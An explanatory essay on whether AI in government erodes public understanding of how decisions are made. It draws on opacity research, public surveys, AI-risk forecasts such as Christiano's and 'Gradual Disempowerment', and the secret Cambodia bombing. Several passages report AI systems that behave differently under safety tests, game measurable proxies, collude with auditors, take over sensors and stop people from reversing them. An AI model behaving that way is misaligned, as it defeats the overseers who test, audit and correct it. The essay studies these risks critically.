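# Would AI Leave People Unaware of How They Are Governed?

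## What it means to know how one is governed

Governments have used computers for decades to help decide individual cases, such as who receives a benefit, which tax return an inspector opens, or how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. An automated decision is a decision about a person or group that a computer system makes, or largely settles before an official signs it. Some of these systems apply rules that a programmer wrote. Others use machine learning, in which software extracts patterns from past records, and people may never have written down or even seen those patterns. The newest are language models, AI systems trained on text that produce text and can also act when connected to other software. As these systems do more of the government's work, people may stop understanding how the state reaches decisions about them. This is usually called opacity, which means that someone affected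 by a decision, or responsible for it, cannot find out how it was made.

The question has become pressing because AI is now part of ordinary office work. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026) reports that in a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, more than 70 percent used AI, but only 18 percent thought governments used it effectively. The survey doesn't show how many decisions AI settles, since a clerk who uses a chatbot to edit an email also counts as a user. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) goes further and describes AI as increasingly part of how governments design policies, deliver services and run their administration. Some AI safety researchers expect something much worse than patchy understanding. They forecast a gradual disempowerment in which people lose influence over their own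 institutions step by step.

### Five things to know about a decision

Suppose a woman opens a letter that stops her housing benefit. There are five separate things she could know, or fail to know, about it:

- that a system is in use at all, and had a hand in her letter;
- what rule it applies, meaning what it counts for or against a claimant;
- why her own case came out as it did;
- what the system does overall: how many people it cuts off, how often wrongly, and whether its mistakes fall on some groups more than others;
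- who can change it, which covers both the person who could reverse her case and the people who could alter the system or switch it off.

People can know one of these things without knowing the others. She may know that the office stops payments above a certain income but not know why it stopped hers, because the income figure on her file belongs to someone else. She may get a full and truthful explanation of her own case and never learn that thousands of other files contain the same error. A statistician at the ministry may have a good estimate of the error rate but know nothing about any single case.

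An example from medicine shows how a correct answer to one of these questions can hide the answer to another. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Adams, 2023) discusses a model trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model rated patients with asthma as safer than others because, in the hospital records, they died less often. They died less often because doctors had sent them to intensive care. A hospital that used the scores to choose whom to send home would therefore have sent home people who badly needed hospital care. If one of them asked why, "Your asthma lowered your risk score" would correctly explain the decision but would not justify it. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) makes the same distinction. Someone who asks why a bank refused them a credit card wants reasons that would justify the refusal, as well as its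 cause.

People often use "transparency", "explanation" and "interpretability" as synonyms, but an office can supply one and withhold the others. Transparency means making information about a system or decision available, whether or not anyone understands it. An agency that publishes fifty thousand lines of code is transparent even if no claimant can read them. An explanation is an account, given to a particular person, of why a particular decision came out as it did. Interpretability is research that tries to work out what an AI model computes internally. The woman with the letter could learn from transparency that a system exists and how often it errs, and from an explanation why it picked her. She would need interpretability only if the rule were a learned pattern that nobody had written down.

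### Who is in the dark

Müller treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, so the same system can be clear to one person and opaque to another. Four roles matter in a government decision: the person affected, the official who handles the file, the minister who answers for the decision or the judge who reviews it, and the builder, who is often a contractor. Adams uses the standard pair of decision-makers and decision-recipients, which is simpler but groups people who need different knowledge. An official needs to know when to overrule a score in one file, a minister needs to know the error rate, and a judge needs to know enough to tell whether the decision was lawful. The builder may know every line of the program but not know that an office treats its output as final.

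Müller sorts cases by how far the ignorance extends. In "shallow" opacity, only the customer does not know the reasons for a decision. A bank may tell them that the system has decided, although its staff could find out why if they wanted to. In "standard" opacity, the usual black box, the experts do not know either. In "deep" opacity, they could not find out even with their best efforts. These differences matter a great deal in practice, because a claimant can learn the reasons through a letter, a lawsuit or a newspaper only if an official or a builder already knows them. Otherwise, somebody has to do research first.

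### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) traces the opacity of algorithms to three sources and argues that each needs its own remedy. The first is secrecy, where a company or state agency withholds how its algorithm works. An example is COMPAS, the American risk score at issue in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*. Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that COMPAS is a statistical model, which any reviewer with statistical training could assess if trade-secret protection did not prevent it. The second source is lack of technical skill. Most people cannot read code, so publishing it does not help them unless someone reads it for them. The third is the scale and complexity of learned models. Such a model may combine millions of numbers, and an expert with full access to them may still be unable to explain, in terms a person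 could follow, why the model preferred one applicant to another.

Rost's April 2026 paper extends this exercise from single algorithms to the institutions that oversee AI. It compares six arrangements and finds a different form of opacity in each.

| Form | What blocks the view | Rost's example | Does disclosure help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | The owner withholds facts that a reviewer could understand | Sentencing scores in US courts | Yes |
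| Complexity | There is more material than the overseer can review | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with over 1,250 authorised AI devices | Partly |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn words such as "fairness" into technical specifications, without a democratic mandate | The EU's AI Act | Partly |
| Epistemic | No method of verification fits: inspectors can count centrifuges but not an AI model's abilities | Nuclear inspection as a pattern for AI treaties | No |
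| Adversarial | The system behaves differently during tests | The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models | No |
| Self-referential | The company under oversight writes the rules and judges its own compliance | Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies | No |

The adversarial and self-referential forms of opacity have no counterpart in Burrell's list. Rost cites evidence that advanced models can tell a safety test from ordinary use with nearly 80 percent accuracy, and that their output changes accordingly. An evaluator could then have everything that could be disclosed about a model, including the numbers that make it up and its training records, and still not know how it will behave once people rely on it. Self-referential opacity can be seen in the AI company Anthropic's revision of its safety policy in May 2025, and it has little to do with missing facts. Outside observers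 described the revision as a weakening, but no external body had the standing to object or demand a justification. More disclosure from the same source does little good in either situation, because both lack an independent way to test what a system reports.

This classification rests on limited evidence, because Rost rated only six cases, alone, using a framework Rost had devised. Rost also acknowledges that the most capable AI systems in the sample have the weakest institutions around them, so nobody can tell from these cases whether capability or poor institutional design causes the problems. The FDA fits this pattern poorly. It oversees more sophisticated technology than the courts that use sentencing scores, yet Rost found it under strain on only one of six measures, compared with three for sentencing.

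Rost also says what would count against the pattern, for instance a simple system whose behaviour changes under test. Volkswagen's diesel cars are an example from outside AI. Their software recognised an emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only while the test lasted, and researchers exposed the gap by measuring exhaust on the road. So the behaviour does not require great capability. But Volkswagen's engineers put it there on purpose, so at least the builder knew. A learned model can pick up a similar habit in training without anyone intending it. Rost's six forms are best taken as a list of things to look for. The claim that opacity changes in kind as AI grows more capable is still a hypothesis, and Rost presents it as one.

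### What people knew already

People never understood a great deal about how they are governed, so any loss of understanding would start from a low baseline. In August 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania tested the civic knowledge of 1,034 American adults. *A Third of Americans Cannot Name the Three Branches of Government* (Rozansky, 2026) reports that 65 percent could name the executive, legislative and judicial branches, compared with 70 percent in 2025 and 65 percent in 2024, with no clear trend. Asked about the rights in the First Amendment, 73 percent named freedom of speech and 43 percent named freedom of religion. Only 12 percent named the right to petition the government, the one most directly useful for getting a decision changed, and 24 percent could not name any right.

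Few people in Britain know that AI is used in public services. For *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute worked with the Alan Turing Institute to survey 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 about eight uses of AI. Of those who answered, 93 percent had heard of driverless cars and 90 percent had heard of facial recognition in policing. Only 18 percent had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, the lowest figure for any of the eight, although it was already in use and driverless cars were not yet part of everyday life. General ignorance of AI cannot be the reason, since the British government's tracking survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, found that nearly everyone online was aware of AI.

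A later poll gives similar evidence. Government Transformation's *Majority of UK adults unaware of how government uses AI, research finds* reports that 75 percent of 1,000 adults could not name a current use of AI by government. Appian, which sells automation software and so has an interest in the subject, commissioned the poll. Naming a use from memory is also harder than recognising one on a list.

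In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, researchers asked people about their own experience with chatbots but not with the other uses of AI, because people would probably find it hard to say whether those uses had ever affected them. Unlike a chatbot user, someone whose benefit claim went through a scoring system may have nothing to remember. People also worried about uses they hadn't known about. 59 percent said the use of AI in welfare worried them, more than three times the share who had heard of it before the survey.

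By these figures, many people never understood how they are governed, so AI cannot take that understanding from them, and anyone who measures its effects against a fully informed citizenry will exaggerate the damage. But ignorance of how government is set up is easier to fix than ignorance of how it uses AI. An American who cannot name the three branches can look them up in a minute or hire a lawyer who knows them. A claimant who wonders whether software scored her file may find nothing to consult, even with a lawyer's help.

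### Are human officials any clearer?

A natural retort is that nobody ever knew why officials decided as they did. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019) develop this into a much-discussed argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They accept that transparency is important, but suspect that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overrate how much anyone can learn about a human decision. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, puts the argument more bluntly in order to attack it: opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker, so the demand that it be more transparent is mistaken.

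Psychological research supports the first premise. Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked them to pick the more attractive face. The experimenters then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. A caseworker who explains a refusal may sincerely be doing something similar. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes other research into why people demand transparency from algorithms but not from judges, recruiters and doctors. The psychologists concluded that people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

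Adams denies that the two kinds of opacity are equal. A doctor may be unable to report what moved her, but she learned her habits of judgement from a profession whose training, guidelines and customs other people can study. The reason for her decision may lie in those shared norms, and an outsider can then find it there even if she can't state it. Adams sees no comparable social setting that would explain what a learned model does, even though people choose its data and adjust its settings. The argument also applies to a benefits office, which has a manual, supervisors, targets and customary ways of working. It holds best for routine decisions, and is less helpful when an interviewer dislikes an applicant's accent but records a different reason. The contrast is also less clear for language models, which learn from human writing and may have absorbed some of the same norms, though how reliably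 they follow them needs to be tested.

Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, challenge the other premise of the double standard argument. Even if people and algorithms were equally opaque, they argue, it would sometimes be right to demand more of the algorithm. One reason to agree, in the case of government, is that a faulty system repeats its fault in every office that uses it, while a caseworker with a hidden prejudice harms the people whose files they handle, and a colleague may decide differently. But a system is easier to test. An auditor can run it again with one detail changed, such as the postcode, and see whether the result changes. The same test doesn't work on a caseworker, who will remember the first file. The double standard argument succeeds against anyone who assumes that human government was transparent. It does not show that people would understand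 government equally well if software replaced officials, because much of what outsiders know about officials comes from the manuals, colleagues and customs around them, which a change of system can remove.

### Ignorance and powerlessness

Not knowing how a decision was made is a different problem from being unable to change it, and either can occur without the other. A regulator can order a company to shut down a system without understanding how it works inside, as Rost notes, and the FDA's legal power to recall devices does not depend on its staff following every calculation. Similarly, a claimant can win an appeal and get her money back without learning how the software scored her.

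Knowledge without power is just as common. International nuclear inspectors identified Iran's violations of its safeguards obligations years before the formal finding of a breach in June 2025. Rost describes a similar problem at the UK's AI Security Institute, which as of early 2026 could test a new model only if the developer agreed and had no authority to block the release of one it considered unsafe. Even a minister who fully understood such a model could not have blocked its release without a law to act under.

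People need some idea of how they are being governed before they can contest it. The British public seems to want help with both understanding and contesting decisions. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 65 percent said that procedures for appealing against AI decisions would make them more comfortable with the technology, and 61 percent said the same of information on how the systems reached decisions about them. Appeals can also produce knowledge, because an office that has to defend a decision before a tribunal must first find out how the decision was made, which sometimes even its own officials did not know.

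## The forecast that people will lose sight of how their institutions work

When a tribunal makes an office explain a decision, somebody in or near the office can usually piece together what happened. Some AI safety researchers expect people to lose this ability, even if nobody plans it. They forecast that governments and companies will give more and more work to AI systems because the systems do it well, until people can find out what these institutions are doing only by asking the systems.

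### Better figures, worse results

An early version of this forecast appeared in Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), a post on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers discuss their work. Christiano thought AI failure would probably look more like business as usual than like the stereotyped catastrophe, in which a powerful machine takes its makers by surprise. He began with a small example. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred messages and keep the one that works. A friend who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he hopes for has to understand the question, because trial and error won't work when no quick result shows whether the help was any good.

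Much of government has the same difficulty. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than the crimes it prevented, and a ministry can measure satisfaction in a survey more easily than how well people live. Institutions already tend to favor what they can count. Machine learning strengthens this tendency because it searches through an enormous number of possible actions and keeps those that score well.

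In Christiano's scenario, an institution chooses a measurable proxy for its goal and trains its systems to improve that proxy. For a while, the proxy and the goal improve together. Then the systems get better at searching for ways to improve the proxy and find some that do nothing for the goal. Christiano expects police systems that aim to reduce complaints to end up suppressing complaints, concealing police failures and giving people a false sense of security. Systems that shape laws to look helpful to constituents would end up weakening people's ability to see problems.

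At first, people notice when a system games its proxy, and they choose a better proxy or forbid the trick. Eventually the systems become too complicated for people to find the flaws by thinking about them, so people give that job to other systems, which also learn by trial and error to meet a measurable target. People then have no independent check. For example, the crime figures and the audit of those figures both come from software that is rewarded for good news.

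Christiano doubts that most people would ever agree that something had gone wrong. Many would vaguely sense a problem, and some would back reformers who didn't know what to reform. Experts would disagree in good faith, because people really would be getting richer for a while and the loss of control would resemble ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

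The second half of the post adds a more dramatic danger, in which AI systems seek influence and behave well in training because that helps them gain it. Military leaders might one day issue an order and find that nothing happens. But people could lose sight of how their institutions work without any such rebellion, since in the scenario of the first half every system may be doing exactly what its training rewarded.

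Christiano didn't think this future was the most likely one. Christiano wrote in the comments under the post that the median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and added that the slow stage might look brief to an onlooker. Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, replied that the in-between stage was unstable. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would immediately use it to build more trustworthy AI and to undo things like Facebook's pursuit of clicks, while people who had lost the power to do this would soon lose nearly everything else. If Shulman is right, a long and comfortable period of ignorance is unlikely. But the good outcome depends on people being able to tell which of their systems are trustworthy, and misleading measures would make that harder.

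### The factory nobody can evaluate

In 2021 Christiano wrote a longer story that describes the intermediate stages of the process. At the start, machine learning runs factories, warehouses and building sites, and everything still makes sense to the people in charge. Later, engineers can no longer train a system to produce factory designs that look good to an engineer, because no engineer understands what the robots are doing or why one design is better than another. So people judge by results, and the products sell, investment accounts go up, and cities stay safe in war games.

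The early failures are crude. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports excellent quarterly results with no revenue to support them. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because corrupted messages from the city make everything look fine.

In this forecast, each failure has a sensible remedy, and people apply it. They penalise systems for fraud that comes to light later, audit the auditors, and add satellites and hundreds of cameras. The remedies work, but each one adds machinery that fewer people understand. When people face kidnapping and extortion by drones, governments bring in rules for tracing every attack to an owner, along with surveillance and bookkeeping that no human can follow. People know the rules work because they themselves are safe. Chief executives can talk as if they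 understand their companies because AI assistants supply the talking points. The public has excellent AI tutors and is better educated than before, but the world changes faster than people can learn about it.

For a time, watchdog systems can explain to people why some development is dangerous, and people act on the warning. Later nobody can tell a true alarm from a false one. Ordinary AI auditors report that all is well. Auditors trained to be sceptical always report a problem, and can never demonstrate it in terms a person would understand. Inspectors who take a factory apart find heaps of components they can't identify, and the only way to learn whether it makes widgets or weapons is to ask another AI system. Finally the machines take over the sensors themselves, and no report shows it. (Christiano and others later reduced this problem to a puzzle about a guarded vault, called SmartVault.)

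If the forecast came true at the housing office, the woman with the letter would still know that a system was in use, but she could no longer learn the rule or the reason for her result. The statistician at the ministry could not check the error rate independently, because every estimate of it would come from the systems whose errors were in question.

For much of the story, people could still switch everything off, but they don't because a country that stopped alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can produce good forecasts showing this. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano said people would eventually lose the option because "almost all of the people doing anything in the world" would by then be AI systems, which wouldn't want the changes reversed and could stop anyone who tried.

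The story is fiction, and Christiano described it as somewhat unlikely. In it, the technical problem is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than Christiano expected, each at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile of those expectations. It is useful because it shows how sensible repairs could together leave people ignorant. It also fits some parts of government much better than others. Hardly anyone can check a forecast about a drone war, but a tenant knows whether the rent arrived and what she earned last month. Citizens who know the relevant facts first-hand remain an independent check as long as somebody listens to them.

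### A state that needs its citizens less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from political history. Its authors' worry holds even if each AI system follows its instructions. They argue that governments have worked for people partly because people control them deliberately, such as by voting, and partly because states depend on people. A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so it can't neglect them entirely. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate control, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a state without it.

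The evidence offered for this forecast comes mainly from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. A government that doesn't need to tax its citizens can more easily ignore them, citizens take less part in politics, and the oil money keeps the elite and the army loyal. Other governments could be in a similar position if AI systems produced most of their country's output, and so most of its tax revenue. AI would also replace the people who carry out orders, including soldiers and police, who can refuse to act against the population they come from, and officials, who apply rules with some discretion.

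Kulveit and colleagues see several reasons for governments to adopt AI anyway. States compete, and one that insists on human planners and soldiers may lose to one that doesn't. Software works around the clock, applies a policy consistently and may cost less than staff. It also appeals to rulers who want control, because a system that works as intended takes no bribes, builds no power base and has no convictions that would lead it to challenge an order. An honest government would welcome much of that too, but it would lose officials who object to a bad policy or tell a journalist about it.

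People then lose their understanding in two ways. The first concerns individual decisions. A parliamentary committee can question a civil servant, but an AI system's decision process may be too complex for people to review meaningfully, and any review may rely on more AI. An oversight board could keep all its legal powers and still see only what the reviewing software passed on.

The law could also become unreadable to people. Politicians may ask AI what legislation to pass, how to write it and what the existing law means. If AI systems come to do most of the drafting and interpreting, rules may start to suit machines better than people, and citizens would need an AI to tell them what the law requires. Most people already need a lawyer for a complicated tax dispute, but that lawyer can read the tax code, whereas lawyers would also need AI to understand the kind of law that Kulveit and colleagues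 imagine.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In "relative" disempowerment, life may be good, with less crime and better services. Elections go on and politicians nominally decide, but citizens can't follow or influence what the government does. In "absolute" disempowerment, the state pursues its own survival, treats human input as a source of error or a security risk, and leaves people struggling to keep basic freedoms. Unawareness is mainly a danger of the relative outcome, since good services give people little reason to look into how they are governed. In the absolute outcome, people would know that something was badly wrong, even if they couldn't say how the system worked.

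Kulveit and colleagues doubt that other institutions could hold the state in check, because they expect remedies in one part of society to shift the problem to another. For example, if AI took most jobs and the government supported everyone from the proceeds, this would prevent poverty but make citizens dependent on a state that no longer depended on them.

The comparison with oil is suggestive but inconclusive. Norway has drawn great wealth from oil for decades and remains a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil and it kept taxing its citizens. So a state may keep answering to its people out of habit and law after its financial need for them has weakened. No country has tested how long such habits last when AI also replaces the officials and the police.

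### The shared argument

Put together, the forecasts make an argument with six premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

1. Institutions hand decisions to AI because it is faster or cheaper than staff, and because their rivals do the same. This is partly observed. Officials use AI widely, but nobody has a good count of the decisions it settles.
2. Builders train and judge AI systems by what they can measure, which differs from what the public wants. This is observed, and older than AI: officials were improving figures instead of services long before machine learning.
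3. As systems become more capable and more numerous, people can't follow how they reach decisions and judge them by results instead. This is observed for some single models, which even their builders can't explain. For whole institutions it is an extrapolation.
4. In time, people can learn the results only through AI, and so have no independent check. This is extrapolated and contested. Shulman expects people to use good AI to repair bad AI, and many results of government stay visible to the people they affect.
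5. A state that gets its money, administration and security from AI has less reason to answer to its citizens. This is extrapolated from oil states. Kulveit and colleagues rely on it, but Christiano's scenario works without it.
6. People don't notice in time to reverse the process, or they notice and can't. This is the most contested premise.

Someone could accept all the claims about measurement and complexity and still reject the forecast, because the step from a model that is hard to understand to a government that people cannot understand comes in the later premises. The argument is also weaker as a prediction than as a warning, because a government that reads it can keep some human caseworkers and paper records, which would make the fourth premise false in that country.

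### If the results are good, does it matter?

So far, this section has discussed understanding as something people need to stay in control. The philosopher John Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), nearly a decade before Kulveit and colleagues, that people are owed this understanding even when the decisions are good. Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in and understand public decisions. This can happen without a computer seizing power, and even if a human still signs every decision.

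Danaher based the argument on one by the political philosopher David Estlund about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Estlund held that even if experts reliably made better decisions, they would have no right to rule unless they could justify those decisions in terms that other people could understand. Danaher argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because a legitimate procedure must allow people to take part in it and understand it, and this reliance limits their ability to do either.

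Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse. People used to shelve books with books and furniture with furniture, and anyone could learn the system. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is room, so unrelated goods sit side by side. Workers know this is meant to save space and time, and they might approve of it, but they can find an item only by following the route the software plots. Danaher fears that public decisions could become just as hard to follow as useful systems are added one after another, each built on the last.

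Danaher argues that citizens need more than the general idea a government might think sufficient, for instance that a tax system picks out likely evaders. They don't need every technical detail, but the state is using force against them, and respecting them as equals means letting them examine and challenge the factors it relies on. Danaher also doesn't think a human reviewer solves the problem. The system may be too complex for the reviewer to follow, or only a few specialists may be able to follow it, in which case everyone else must trust them and rule by experts replaces rule by algorithm. Danaher adds that if citizens used a personal AI assistant to explain official systems, they could end up deferring to the assistant.

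Danaher doesn't conclude that people should sabotage the systems. An understaffed tax agency may catch more evasion with software, and a well-built system may treat minorities more fairly than prejudiced officials do. The argument sets too high a standard, because citizens already rely on experts they can't check, as Danaher admits, and by that measure much of present-day government falls short of full legitimacy. The argument is strongest as a claim about degree, that a government loses some legitimacy when it gets harder to understand and needs benefits to weigh against that loss.

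Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, thinks the benefits of AI policymaking could be enough to justify it even if nobody understands how the AI reasons. Sætra imagines a society that finds a magical decision box of unknown origin and asks whether the society should use it. People give the box goals and limits, and it returns policies. Rigorous tests show that it beats human experts, and nobody has found a major error, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra argues that politics exists to settle a society's values, and that a society should then adopt whatever policies serve those values best. If AI became better than people at finding such policies, Sætra argues, it should have the power to make them. Sætra assumes that AI will become this capable and says the paper is void if it never does.

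Sætra responds to the objection that nobody could understand an AI government by arguing that politicians already accept advice from economists whose methods they can't follow, and judge a new tax system by what it would achieve. Sætra holds that "lack of understandability is the price for better decisions", because people consult experts, human or artificial, to get conclusions they couldn't reach themselves. Sætra also replies to Danaher that AI government only has to improve some things and leave the rest no worse, even if the result isn't ideal.

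That reply succeeds wherever people can see the results. One of Sætra's examples is software that sets speed limits and traffic lights to keep cars moving and prevent deaths. Hospitals and police record deaths independently of the software, so a city could sensibly keep a system that nobody understood and drop it if deaths went up. The reply fails when the system also produces the evidence of its own success. Sætra's imaginary society has an independent check from the outset, because the magical box has passed rigorous tests. In Christiano's scenario, people lose that check. Sætra sees part of the problem, and says that people must choose the goals, supervise the system and keep a backup. Sætra also notes that many models trained on data from normal times performed poorly during the Covid-19 pandemic. A backup needs people who still know how to do the work.

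Sætra also argues that AI is transparent by definition as long as nobody hides anything, but that kind of transparency doesn't necessarily give citizens an explanation.

Good results for the country also don't justify a decision to the person who got the letter. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, defines accountability as an obligation to justify a decision to someone, with a possible penalty if the justification is inadequate. A bank that refuses a loan might cite the past success of its scoring method, but the applicant might reasonably doubt that the method is sound, or that it is fair to judge one person by the behaviour of others. Binns applies the principle of public reason from political philosophy, which requires those with power to justify how they use it on grounds that all reasonable people could accept. "The system usually works" is a poor reason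 to give a claimant whose file contains somebody else's income. Binns leaves open which grounds would qualify, so the principle won't settle every case, but with Sætra's box, the average record is the only justification that claimant could be given.

### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026) makes a different criticism of the forecast in *Why do we need social singularity?*, accusing gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, of technological determinism, the assumption that technology follows its own path and society adapts. Jedlička objects that feedback in these scenarios only ever makes matters worse, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and unions in the creative industries have gone on strike for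 rules on the use of AI.

Jedlička expects countries to diverge as well. The European Union has binding rules on AI and a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese state keeps tight control of the technology, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures. Within each country, people whose living depends on AI may defend it against those who have lost work or freedom because of it. Even the expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval that changes how the technology develops, or stops it. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". Forecasting disempowerment could therefore help to prevent it.

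This is a good objection to the claim that disempowerment would be smooth, worldwide and permanent. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why many states would face pressure to automate, but not why all of them would automate to the same extent. Differences between countries would also help people see how they are governed. If one country kept human caseworkers and its neighbour didn't, citizens of both could compare how each treated similar claims, and so partly check the official figures.

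Jedlička overstates the case in one respect, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider ways that society might correct the drift, such as regulation and redistribution, and explain why these could backfire. The historical examples are also limited, because the weavers could see the looms and knew what had happened to their wages, whereas most people in Britain don't know that AI helps to assess benefit claims. People rarely organise against something they haven't heard of. Christiano expected protest too, but thought it would be misdirected. Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt, and doesn't offer the paper as a predictive model.

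The results of an experiment in Britain partly support both sides. For *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) gave people short descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions, some with human officials in charge and some with AI. When the description stressed that AI had made the service more efficient, people trusted the government more but felt they had less control over it. Trust and the sense of control both dropped sharply when the description instead stressed that nobody could properly assess the AI's decisions, that the office could no longer do without the AI, or that citizens had no clear way to challenge it.

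Wuttke and colleagues use "failure by success" to describe the danger that early gains will encourage governments to adopt more AI before the drawbacks become apparent. Their experiment measured feelings, so it can't show whether anyone had lost control. It does suggest that the public is less passive than the gradual scenarios imply, since people felt uneasy even about a service that worked well. But trust dropped sharply only when the researchers included the problems in the description, and outside an experiment somebody has to discover those problems and make them public.

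## Secret bombing and secret phone surveillance in the United States

American officials hid two very large programmes from the public for years: the bombing of Cambodia in 1969 and 1970, and the bulk collection of phone records, which a secret court approved in 2006. In both cases, their records or reports also misled colleagues and overseers. Officials kept these secrets without any help from AI, so the two cases give the forecasts a baseline for how long a government can keep its citizens unaware and what it takes to end the secret.

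### How the Air Force hid the bombing of Cambodia

Cambodia was officially neutral in the Vietnam War, but North Vietnamese troops and their guerrilla allies, the Viet Cong, used bases along its border with South Vietnam. On 15 March 1969 President Richard Nixon authorised B-52 bombers to attack the bases and insisted on secrecy. He and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted to keep the news from Congress and the press. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* (2017) explains that the North Vietnamese would know about the raids at once but couldn't complain, because they denied being in Cambodia. Kissinger later said he and Nixon had meant to acknowledge the first strike as soon as Cambodia or North Vietnam protested, but neither did.

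The Air Force hid the raids among ordinary ones. B-52s already flew regularly from Guam to bomb South Vietnam, and radar stations guided them to the point where they dropped their bombs. Officers briefed the secret missions as if they were also raids on South Vietnam. Once the planes were in the air, a radar station at Bien Hoa, in South Vietnam, sent new coordinates that took them across the border. Kissinger had suggested not telling the crews where they were really going, but the pilots and navigators would have noticed from their instruments. Their commander therefore told them, but not the rest of the crew.

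Major Hal Knight supervised the radar crews at Bien Hoa. On the afternoon before a mission, a courier brought him the real targets in a plain envelope. His crews did the calculations, prepared the computer tapes and sent the coordinates to the planes that night. Afterwards Knight burned every paper that showed where the bombs had fallen. The report that went up the chain of command gave the coordinates of the original target in South Vietnam.

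Some officials still needed the truth and got it through private "back-channel" messages. To order fuel, bombs and spare parts, the Pentagon also had to track flying hours and munitions, which it did through what Kissinger called double bookkeeping. The Secretary of Defense, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a few others knew about the raids, and Kissinger briefed a handful of leaders in Congress. Nobody told the Secretary of the Air Force, even though the planes belonged to the Air Force.

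By May 1970 the B-52s had flown 3,875 secret sorties (flights by one aircraft), according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In August 1973, Time gave a lower figure of 3,630, based on Senate testimony, and reported that the bombs weighed more than 100,000 tons in total.

### From a newspaper story to the Senate hearings

On 9 May 1969, William Beecher reported in the New York Times that American B-52s had raided bases in Cambodia, citing sources in the Nixon administration. At Kissinger's request, the FBI tapped the phones of 17 White House and Pentagon officials but did not find a leaker. Beecher's story was true, but it did not end the secrecy. Readers couldn't check it, and an official who looked up the raids in the ordinary files would have found them recorded as strikes in South Vietnam. A year later, when Nixon announced on television that American troops were entering Cambodia, he said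 the United States had not moved against the bases there in the previous five years.

Knight's misgivings about the false reports led to two bad performance ratings. The Air Force passed him over for promotion, and he resigned. In December 1972 he wrote to Senator William Proxmire, a well-known critic of the Pentagon, who forwarded the letter to Senator Harold Hughes of the Armed Services Committee. In March 1973 the committee asked the Defense Department for its records of air operations in Cambodia. The department sent a report that listed no B-52 attacks before May 1970.

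Hughes waited for a witness who would have to answer. On 12 July General George Brown, who had commanded the Air Force in Vietnam at the time of the first raids, came before the Senate Armed Services Committee to be confirmed as head of the entire Air Force. Hughes asked him whether there had been air strikes in Cambodia before May 1970. Brown asked to continue in private, and then said there had been. Four days later the Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, acknowledged the bombing. The committee heard witnesses until 9 August, and its published record, *Bombing in Cambodia* (1973), runs to 512 pages.

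The hearings established what had happened more clearly than who was responsible. Melvin Laird, who had been Secretary of Defense during the raids, said he had approved a separate reporting procedure but no falsification. Kissinger called the falsification deplorable and said the White House hadn't known of it. The committee then released a November 1969 memorandum from General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, with Laird's initials on it. Time reported that Wheeler's memorandum recommended sending 41 B-52s into Cambodia while others bombed cover targets elsewhere, "thereby providing a credible story for replies to press inquiries". Laird still denied authorising any falsification. In July 1974 the House Judiciary Committee left the false records out of its articles of impeachment against Nixon.

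Wheeler argued that the false records were not intended to deceive, because the key people in the chain of command knew the truth. But the Pentagon admitted in its report to Congress that people who had not been told the secret "could not perceive a difference" between these flights and any others. Those people included officers and officials who would ordinarily have been responsible for the bombing and might have objected to it.

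### Did the computers mislead anyone?

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had written the early conversational program ELIZA, used the Cambodia affair as a warning in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In Weizenbaum's account, people at the Pentagon rigged its computers to turn true strike reports into false ones. Senior officials felt privileged to read these secret reports and believed them because a computer had produced them, so the deception eventually misled the people who had ordered it.

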